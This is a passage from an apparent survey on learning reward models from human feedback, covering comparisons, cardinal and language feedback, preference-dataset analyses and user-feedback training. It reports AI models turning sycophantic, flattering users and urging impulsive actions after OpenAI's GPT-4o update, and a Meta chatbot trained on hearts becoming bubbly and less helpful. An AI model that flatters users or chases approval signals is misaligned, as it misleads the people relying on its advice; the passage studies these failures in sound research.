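Real reward models have far more than two features, and seemingly minor design choices can affect which ones they rely on. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model trained on the same comparisons, with the same loss and the same six language models. One kind computes the reward from the language model's internal representation of the whole answer. The other, which Direct Preference Optimization uses, computes it from the probability that the model assigns to the answer's exact words. The first kind was usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated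 test answers, but the second did as well or better on mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the second kind of reward model's reliance on particular words. Raising the reward of one answer may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. They also tested whether the second kind does worse because it has to learn to write good answers as well as judge them. On a task of recognizing routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, it judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, although it could not produce any correct routes.

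### When the ambiguity does harm

The gap between (1, 1) and (2, 0) does no harm as long as accuracy and confidence keep rising together, because both sets of weights rank the available answers identically. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. They treat a source of feedback as a function $f$ from the true reward to the data that a learner sees, and a use of the reward, such as finding the best policy, as another function $g$. The feedback is sufficient for that use if

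$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. In words, rewards that the data cannot tell apart must lead to the same result.

Most of the feedback sources studied give enough information to find the best policy in the environment where people gave the feedback. Error-free comparisons do not, because they reveal only how the options rank, not how much better one is than another.

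The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues note that if deployment involves very different situations from training, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. They also prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other allows. But most of the sources they examined leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. These sources were demonstrations and evaluations of behaviour, without explanations.

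### Comparisons that fit no reward

So far we have assumed that the labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Comparisons reveal a lot when this is true. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated a labeller who followed the model when choosing between numbers and whose preferences had two separate peaks. A small network recovered the shape of both peaks from about 33,000 comparisons. But the researchers also found that a wrong assumption about how labellers choose can result in badly adapted models.

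Xing's attention model shows how this can happen. In it, only part of the difference between two answers affects the labeller's choice. Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. B and C are versions of the same text that differ in one line, so the labeller sees at once which is better. A is worded quite differently, and the labeller skims it. The table adds numbers to an example of Xing's. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of a choice with probability $q$, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, equal the gap in reward.

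| Pair | True gap | Share that the labeller notices | Log-odds | How often the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 55% |
| B against C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55% |

If a single reward explained these choices, A's lead over C would equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. That would be 1.2, but the observed figure is 0.2. Xing proves that a fitting reward exists if and only if there is no such discrepancy around any cycle of compared answers $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_K$:

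$$\ell_{i_1 i_2} + \ell_{i_2 i_3} + \dots + \ell_{i_K i_1} = 0,$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the log-odds that people choose $i$ over $j$. Here the sum is $0.2 + 1 - 0.2 = 1$. Low attention is harmless if it is equally low for every pair, because it shrinks all the gaps by the same factor. The trouble comes from attention that varies.

Standard training produces a reward model even when the condition fails. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by their average share of wins, which is 55% for A and 59% for B. The fitted rewards are 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first even though A is the best answer and wins a majority against each rival. B's reward is raised by the one comparison in which the labeller saw the difference clearly. Collecting more labels of the same kind would make this wrong ranking more certain.

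Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 real votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce about 2.5%. The excess is statistically significant but small, and fitting a single reward to the votes loses only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Inattention may not be the cause, because votes from different people on different questions can form cycles when pooled, even if each person is consistent.

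### Four explanations of 60%

Even if a labeller's comparisons contain no cycles, the fitted reward may not be the one the labeller intended. In Xing's model, the log-odds that one answer beats another equal $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap in quality, $\beta$ is attention and $\eta$ is a habit unrelated to quality. If one answer wins 60% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.4, but very different values of $\eta$, $\beta$ and $\Delta$ could produce that result.

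| Situation | True gap $\Delta$ | Attention $\beta$ | Habit $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner is slightly better, and people see it | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner is far better, but people barely notice | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The winner is worse, but people have a habit of choosing it | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Xing proves that any candidate reward can be made consistent with any set of labels by assuming the habit $\eta = \ell - \beta\Delta$. Even with a larger reward model or a statistical prior, comparisons cannot determine the reward without some assumption about attention and habits.

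This result is limited because it lets the habit vary freely from pair to pair, and such a habit can explain any set of labels. If developers could rule habits out, the labels would determine which answer is better in every compared pair, though not by how much. Some habits are easy to detect. For example, showing each pair in both orders reveals a tendency to choose whichever answer comes second. A consistent liking for concise answers or familiar formats is harder to detect because it adds a fixed bonus to each answer, which satisfies the cycle condition exactly and cannot be distinguished from reward by comparisons alone.

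### How much a preference matters

Comparisons also convey the strength of a preference poorly. Suppose two people prefer answer A by 2 points each, and a third prefers answer B by 10. B is better by 2 points on average. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two choose A 88% of the time and the third almost always chooses B, so A wins about 59% of the votes, and a reward model trained on the pooled votes scores A higher. Raising the third person's preference to 100 points would barely change this, because they already choose B almost every time.

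A single evaluator can run into the same problem. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of action is always worth 1. Another is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but in the rest the evaluator misses its value and counts it as 0. The first kind wins most comparisons even though the second has a much higher average.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average satisfaction this can cost when users differ. They score each user's satisfaction with an answer from 0 to 1. A parameter $s$ measures how sharply choices follow these scores. At $s = 5$, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. They prove that if each user supplies one comparison, then for every training method there are populations in which the best achievable average is at least

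$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

times what the method achieves. At $s = 5$ the factor is about 2.5, even with infinitely many users.

The worst-case loss still depends on the training method. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains toward a mix of answers that no other mix beats in head-to-head votes, comes close to this limit. For standard preference training, the worst-case factor is at least about twice as large when $s$ is large, and it can grow exponentially with $s$ if the policy must also stay near its starting model. Gölz and colleagues don't estimate the loss for a typical population.

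The strength of a preference matters even when only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the best model from ordinal feedback, which only ranks answers. The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Suppose the first model gives the better answer to a medical question and the second writes the better birthday poem. Two developers agree with both judgments, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about the poem. They supply identical labels, so any algorithm gives them the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

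The theorem assumes that labels contain no errors. With Bradley–Terry noise, how often one answer beats another reveals the difference between their rewards, which is how Wang and colleagues recovered rewards from comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the share of wins doesn't measure importance. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as equally large. Also, most datasets compare any given pair only once, so there is no share of wins to measure.

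One proposed alternative to comparisons is cardinal feedback, which measures how much better one answer is than another. Five labellers gave over 25,000 judgements of how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. They reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A modified form of Direct Preference Optimization then fits the differences in reward to these amounts.

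In one test, the candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say directly which they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, versus 83% for training on comparisons. A larger experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset. The two methods picked the preferred answer about equally often, at 51.6% with amounts and 51.1% with comparisons. Weighting each case by the amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% versus 66.7%. This pattern is expected if the amounts shift a model's limited capacity towards what labellers consider important.

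The labellers said what they would pay but never paid it, and people don't always act on such statements. Whitfill and Slocum also rescale the amounts so that they have the same spread for every labeller. This makes labellers comparable but removes any difference in how strongly they care overall, so the method doesn't resolve the case of the two mild preferences and the strong one.

Knowing how much a labeller would pay for an answer also wouldn't determine the separate weights of accuracy and confidence. If a labeller would pay \$2 for the accurate, confident answer, the developers learn only that the two weights add up to 2. Cardinal feedback shows how much an improvement is worth, but the developers need either different pairs of answers or the labeller's reason to find out which feature made it valuable.

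### Feedback as a choice among options

To combine a reason with comparisons, a learner needs some way to turn words into evidence about rewards. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one that covers many forms of feedback. They treat feedback as a choice $c^*$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$. A grounding function $\psi$ links each option to behaviour, and people are more likely to choose options linked to behaviour with a higher reward:

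$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(s\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(s\, r(\psi(c))\big)}.$$

When the options are two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model. When a person switches a robot off, the options were to switch it off or let it carry on, so the robot can infer that standing still was better than what it was about to do. When a person gives an instruction in words, the options are all the instructions they could have given, and the grounding is the set of behaviours consistent with each. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward.

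Suppose the learner thinks the labeller's weights on accuracy and confidence are equally likely to be (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). The labeller can say either "be accurate", which is linked to an answer with one extra point of accuracy, or "sound confident", which is linked to an answer with one extra point of confidence. With $s = 1$, a labeller with weights (2, 0) says "be accurate" 88% of the time, compared with 50% for (1, 1) and 12% for (0, 2). After hearing "be accurate", the learner's belief in (2, 0) rises from 33% to 59%, while its belief in (1, 1) stays at 33%.

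That last figure would not fall even if labellers never made mistakes, because someone who valued both qualities equally might have said either. The original explanation was more useful because it also included the statement that tone did not matter, which such a person would have had no reason to make.

The framework shows why learning from words can be risky. In a comparison, the learner knows both options, but with a remark it has to guess what else the person might have said. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still has obeyed, but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The robot can infer this only if it considers what other instructions the person could have given. They warn that a wrong guess about the options can make the inferred reward worse. If the model of the person is wrong, the inferred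 reward might even be worse than one a designer wrote by hand.

### When language provably helps

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from feedback in words can be exponentially more efficient than learning from a reward. In their setup, an agent repeatedly acts and receives text, but never sees its reward. It considers a set of hypotheses, each a written description of the problem, and rules out those that the feedback contradicts.

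The proof assumes that the true description is among the hypotheses and that the agent can work out from any hypothesis how good an action would be. The agent also needs a verifier, which checks whether a piece of feedback is consistent with a hypothesis. The feedback must be unbiased, so that over many remarks no false hypothesis fits better than the true one.

How fast the agent learns depends on the transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for every action, two hypotheses that fit all the feedback so far disagree about its reward. Xu and colleagues calculate it for a reasoning problem with $L$ steps and $|\mathcal{S}|$ options for each. The last column leaves out constant factors.

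| Feedback on an attempt | Growth of the dimension | With 5 steps and 10 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step is right | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ | 50 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

They also prove that, by this measure, learning from words is never harder than learning from rewards if the feedback distinguishes any two hypotheses that assign different rewards. To test the approach, they had a language model propose several hypotheses that fit the feedback and score possible actions under each. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, this earned more reward than having the model reason its way to one action at a time.

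These results measure how quickly an agent solves one problem, not what it does in new cases. The full solution has the lowest figure in the table because it leaves nothing to learn about that problem. But it may not include any reasoning that applies to other problems, so a correction or an explanation might well be more useful for generalization. The experiments also kept the feedback in the model's prompt and left its weights unchanged, so they don't show what training on the same feedback would do.

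The assumption about the verifier is the most doubtful, because it presumes that the agent can understand what people mean. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that language models have inductive biases in how they interpret feedback. They observe that when someone states the best action outright, a model often takes it without working out the wider reward. This is efficient in a single game of Battleship, but a model could in the same way learn to give the right answer about this egg without learning anything about eggs in general.

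### What the labeller meant

An explanation has to be interpreted, and its words alone don't determine which interpretation is correct. "The tone did not matter" could mean that tone never matters, that it doesn't matter in factual answers, or that both answers were polite enough. Only the first interpretation clearly gives tone a weight of zero for every future question.

The labeller's explanation could also be wrong. Suppose the labeller's choices follow weights of (1, 1), but the labeller believes that tone played no part. A learner that trusts the explanation adopts (2, 0) and scores the new pair +2, whereas the labeller's choices imply a score of −0.5. Someone has to decide whether the model should follow the labeller's choices or stated reasons. In the case of confidence and accuracy, most developers would presumably follow the stated reason, but it then no longer counts as unbiased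 evidence about the reward behind the choices.

Learners can also misjudge how hard people are trying to teach them. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares people who simply do what they want done with people who choose their actions to be informative. A robot that expects informative behaviour can learn more from it. But Milli and Dragan prove that the literal interpretation is more robust to a wrong assumption when the robot doesn't know which kind of person it faces, and their experiments with human data support this. This complicates the example of the robot and the water, where the literal reading seems foolish, because a robot that looks beyond the literal meaning can go wrong if it has the wrong model of the speaker.

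One response is to treat an interpretation of feedback as a guess and test it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) introduces TRACE, a method that extracts possible requirements from a person's remarks and tries each one before relying on it. On a film recommendation task, TRACE met the hidden requirements within 20 attempts 73% of the time, compared with 42% for the best prompting method. It was also more robust to errors in the extracted requirements than a method that simply accumulated them, provided it could reliably detect failed guesses.

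To test whether the labeller values accuracy over confidence, the developers could show them an accurate but hesitant answer next to a confident but less accurate one. If the explanation was right, the labeller will usually choose the more accurate one. This is an ordinary comparison, but without the explanation the developers might not have thought to ask for it.

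## What preference data and deployed chatbots reveal

Accuracy and confidence were an invented example of two qualities that always occur together. Most real datasets record labellers' choices but not their reasons, so analysts have to infer which qualities labellers reward. Early studies picked a quality in advance and checked whether labellers favoured it. Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, and Singhal and colleagues (2024) tested length. This approach only finds biases that someone has thought to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) cites both studies and offers a method that doesn't require choosing the qualities in advance.

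### Thirty-two ways for two answers to differ

An embedding model first turns each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other captures how the answers differ. People can't readily interpret the resulting numbers, so the team trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs them from only a few features at a time. For each dataset it learns 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in a phrase such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies this phrase to 300 other pairs, and the team drops a feature if the results don't match the feature's activity.

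Labels come in only at the last step, a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $z_j$ is how much more strongly feature $j$ appears in answer A than in answer B, and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ separates a liking for bullet points, say, from a liking for the longer answers that tend to contain them. Without it, as Movva and colleagues report, features that resemble length appear among the preferences.

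The team applied the method to seven datasets. They left out questions with an objectively right answer, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The results therefore concern style, tone and values, and can't show how much labellers care about accuracy. On the remaining questions, the features predicted labellers' choices better than chance, with about two thirds of the improvement that a full reward model achieved.

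A comparison can reveal a preference only if the two answers differ in that respect, so whoever generates the answers limits what labellers can express. A labeller who cares about the environment can't show this by choosing between two answers that both ignore the environment. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets generated answers differently. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and these differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment had a single model write four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in substance.

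### What the labels reward

The table shows some of the preferences Movva and colleagues found, measured as the change in an answer's chance of winning when it has a given feature, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
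| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some of these preferences contradict each other. Labellers for HH-RLHF, an early dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, favoured refusing unethical requests, while Chatbot Arena's users voted against refusals more strongly than against anything else. Community Alignment's annotators liked optimism without criticism, whereas Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so they may be training models on conflicting preferences.

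The result for sustainability is a case of underdetermination. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators placed themselves on the left or in the centre politically. But the labels fit both "don't bring up irrelevant topics" and "don't bring up sustainability", and a reward model that learned the second rule would give low scores to good answers to questions about the environment. A labeller could separate the two rules with a short remark, for example that the eco-friendly hotels were irrelevant to the question.

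Some of Community Alignment's annotators wrote down their reasons. The researchers had a language model check 5,000 of these explanations against the four features active in each pair, and 60% matched at least one. With four inactive features picked at random, 33% still matched, so the check was lenient. The overlap suggests that the features capture much of what annotators believed they were judging. The explanations that didn't match may contain reasons that the features miss, or they may be too brief to match anything or mistaken, since people often describe their own reasoning badly.

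### Reversing a thousand labels

A reward model can learn a feature that predicts choices even if the feature didn't cause them. Changing the labels shows whether the model learned it. In the Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting data.

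With the original labels, the reward model picked the right answer in 8.9% of the safety questions on RewardBench 2, a standard test on which guessing would score 25%. With 1,000 labels reversed, it scored 46.2%, and its results on other subjects, including mathematics, changed by no more than the margin of error. Although 46.2% is still poor, the improvement shows that a small set of comparisons had taught the model a rule the developer didn't want. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the new reward model.

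The model was retrained without any written explanations, so comparisons alone can give developers considerable control over what a reward model learns. Language helped earlier, when the researchers used a description of the feature to decide which labels to reverse. They also had to judge for themselves that the voters were wrong, because no method of analysis can settle that. They would have faced the same question if the voters had written critiques instead.

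Pooling labels also hides disagreement between annotators. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 48 percentage points, yet an estimated 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs. Giving each annotator their own weight for this one feature, learned from up to 16 conversations, slightly improved predictions of their later choices.

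### Cycles among 32 chatbots

A single score per answer can represent a dislike of refusals, but it can't represent preferences that run in a cycle. Xing found that cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds of Chatbot Arena votes, slightly more than the 2.5% that chance would produce. The analysis used 15,001 votes from 57,477 contests between 64 language models, after Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes.

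The figure for chance comes from simulating the votes 2,000 times with a Bradley–Terry model, which allows no cycles. Few simulations produced a cyclic share as high as the real one (p = 0.008), but the effect is small. Using a single set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a correction for sampling noise, while a comparison from a labeller who is right 73% of the time carries 0.16 bits.

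Pooling votes alone could cause this, even if each person is consistent. Suppose one user ranks three chatbots A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three users prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Pooling different prompts can have the same effect if one chatbot is better at code and another at poetry. The estimated excess was largest for coding prompts, which fits the theory that people overlook differences that take effort to check but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

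The test also scores whole chatbots, whereas a reward model scores individual answers to a known prompt and could account for some of these differences. This evidence suggests that assuming a single score does little harm in the Arena data. The preference against refusals, which creates no cycles, seems a much bigger problem for anyone training on the data.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was markedly more sycophantic than the previous one. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal,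 which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

A thumbs-up is consistent with at least two rules, "give good advice" and "make the user feel good", and the checks before launch did little to show which one the model had learned. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are similar to the signal it had trained on. These users seemed to like the new version. The offline test results were generally good too, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

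Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the signals from users were positive, which it later called the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI had more expressive feedback than a thumbs-up. Testers had voiced their unease in words, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. But the testers mostly worried about tone and style and didn't mention sycophancy, so their feedback was vague, and it was also overruled.

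OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some versions first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight because it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Most of these measures change how OpenAI weighs and checks feedback. A few would let users convey more, for example by giving real-time feedback to directly influence a conversation.

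### Hearts for a friendly goodbye

Meta has published a more controlled experiment with the same kind of signal. Users of its assistant can add a heart to an answer, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Then they trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, with the weights for helpfulness and safety held fixed.

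In live tests, the version with a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with a high weight received 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the higher weight. Too much training on hearts also produced repetitive endings like "Bye! Sending Love!"

Users often left a heart when ending a conversation warmly, so a heart could mean either that the answer helped or that the goodbye was pleasant. The reward model also penalized some appropriate refusals, as voters on Chatbot Arena did. Filtering the training data for safety barely helped.

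Nobody had trained the ten earlier versions of the chatbot to earn hearts. Across those versions, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts, which made hearts look like an excellent measure before this training. But the correlation couldn't show how a model would behave once trained to earn them.

### Corrections that nobody asked for

Users also write feedback during ordinary conversations. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) took 300 conversations from a public collection, removed those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223.

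| What the user does | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| Asks for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | 18 |
| Points out an error without more detail | 13 |
| Praises or thanks the model | 9 |

Only the 18 corrections with content clearly resemble critiques. There are about eight of these per hundred conversations. Even allowing for the several messages in each conversation, that is far more frequent than one heart per thousand messages.

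Other counts are higher because they define feedback more broadly. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o put 26.5% of the messages in a category that includes complaints and refinements of the request, and 1.25% in the category for praise. After the fifth turn, the first category made up 83% of messages. Satisfied users may leave sooner, so unhappy users are probably overrepresented in long conversations.

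Written praise has some of the same problems as a thumbs-up. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the model for carrying out harmful requests, to encourage it to continue.

Feedback of this kind is also hard to extract automatically. The program that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged 134 passages in the conversations they had read, 58 of them correctly. They then ran it on the full collection and obtained about 174,000 examples, so more than half of these may be wrong by their own standard.

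The companies' 2025 accounts mostly describe simpler signals. OpenAI listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Han and colleagues analysed heart and thumb reactions at Meta. They mentioned that the tone of a user's next message and whether the user returns the following day could also serve as signals.

### Training on what users wrote

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, which had only been pretrained, on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 78% of the time. Training on the same number of randomly chosen chats gave 75%, so most of the improvement came from learning to chat rather than from selecting praised answers.

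Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the content of complaints helps. They took requests where the user had been dissatisfied and had GPT-4o mini write two sets of new answers, one from the request alone and one from the request and the complaint. They then trained two small models on each set and scored them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. The table gives the scores without and with the complaint.

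| Conversations | Model | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the complex ones. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the complex requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may then follow such instructions less closely. If so, the models learned from the content of the complaints but generalized it too far, as if a user who asked for labels on one graph wanted extras in every answer.

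Jin and colleagues had better results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their system rewrites an answer in response to the user's complaint, then trains the model, with a summary of that user's tastes in the prompt, to prefer the rewrite to the original. It discards any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original, even if the rewrite addresses the user's complaint. In one experiment, simulated users told the model which step of a mathematical solution seemed wrong, without correcting it. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

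Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip both the rewrite and the reward model. Their method shows the model the user's next message and measures how this changes the probability of each token in the answer it is judging. For a conversation $x$, an answer with tokens $y_i$ and a follow-up $o$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

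Suppose a user asks whether water is wet, yes or no, and complains when the model answers "YES, water is wet." If conditioning on the complaint cuts the model's probability of continuing after "YES" from 60% to 6%, the signal for that continuation is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$, and training makes the model less likely to continue. A follow-up on an unrelated topic barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

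The team trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Training on randomly chosen conversations gave scores of 50.7 and 84.5, and performance on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell slightly. These gains are modest, but nobody had labelled the messages. Pairing each answer with a different user's follow-up would show how much of the gain depends on what people wrote.

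The method was much more effective at learning a single user's taste. A simulated user wanted short, casual answers suitable for beginners, and after 50 exchanges the trained model's answers fit these preferences better than the original model's over 85% of the time. When the simulated user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted. In these experiments, remarks about particular answers carried over to new requests, though the user was another language model with a fixed set of preferences.

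A user's words change the weights only through the model's interpretation of them. If a user asks for a more formal version of one email, the model's interpretation determines whether it becomes more formal in all work emails or in everything it writes. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

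### Whether written feedback would have saved GPT-4o

Collecting comments instead of thumbs might not have prevented OpenAI's sycophancy problem. Some users would probably have complained that the model called every idea brilliant, which identifies the fault in a way a thumbs-down doesn't. But users who enjoyed the flattery could have sincerely described the model as supportive, and someone whose bad business plan it praised might not have known that anything was wrong. If most comments were of this kind, training on them could have made the model just as sycophantic.

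OpenAI's account can't establish whether the form of feedback mattered, because the company changed several things at once and never trained a version of the update on comments. Comparing people who write corrections with people who click buttons wouldn't establish it either. The two groups may differ in their expertise, in what they use the chatbot for and in how annoyed they are, and any of these could explain a difference between the resulting models.

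A fair test would randomly ask half of a group of users to explain their ratings. Developers would then train two copies of the same model, one on ratings alone and one on ratings with explanations, much as Meta varied only the weight on hearts. The test would have to include questions where pleasing the user and helping the user require different answers, because a sycophantic model and a helpful one could look equally good on other questions.

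## What people convey through ratings, critiques and interviews

Having people judge the same answers in two different forms can show what each form of feedback conveys. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) did this with 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. Thirteen crowdworkers rated single answers from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw each pair side by side and chose the better answer or called the two equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. The converted ratings agreed with the side-by-side judgments for only 40.6% of the pairs.

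| Verdicts from ratings and from comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Equal in both | 13.3% |
| Equal in one form, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ties account for most of the mismatch. About 80% of the answers were rated above 4, so two answers often got the same rating. A tie on a coarse scale doesn't contradict a slight preference when the answers are compared side by side. Direct disagreements are more worrying, because the two forms of feedback favored different answers in about a third of the pairs where neither produced a tie.

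Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues checked how often a fourth person's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half a point if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons match 63.1% of the time. If the form of the question made no difference, the second figure should be somewhat higher than that, because it compares two verdicts that each combine several people's answers. The form may therefore still have some effect.

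The annotators also explained their judgments for a few pairs. In one case, the people making comparisons liked one answer for being dense and found the other dull, while the people giving ratings marked the first answer down for its density. Neither the ratings nor the comparisons could show that both groups had noticed the same quality and valued it differently.

The form of feedback used for evaluation also affected which training method seemed better. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label a larger set of answers with both ratings and comparisons, trained a reward model on each kind of label, and used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained reward model raised the chatbot's win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead,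 the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model and 5 with the rating-trained one.

### Reliable answers to definite questions

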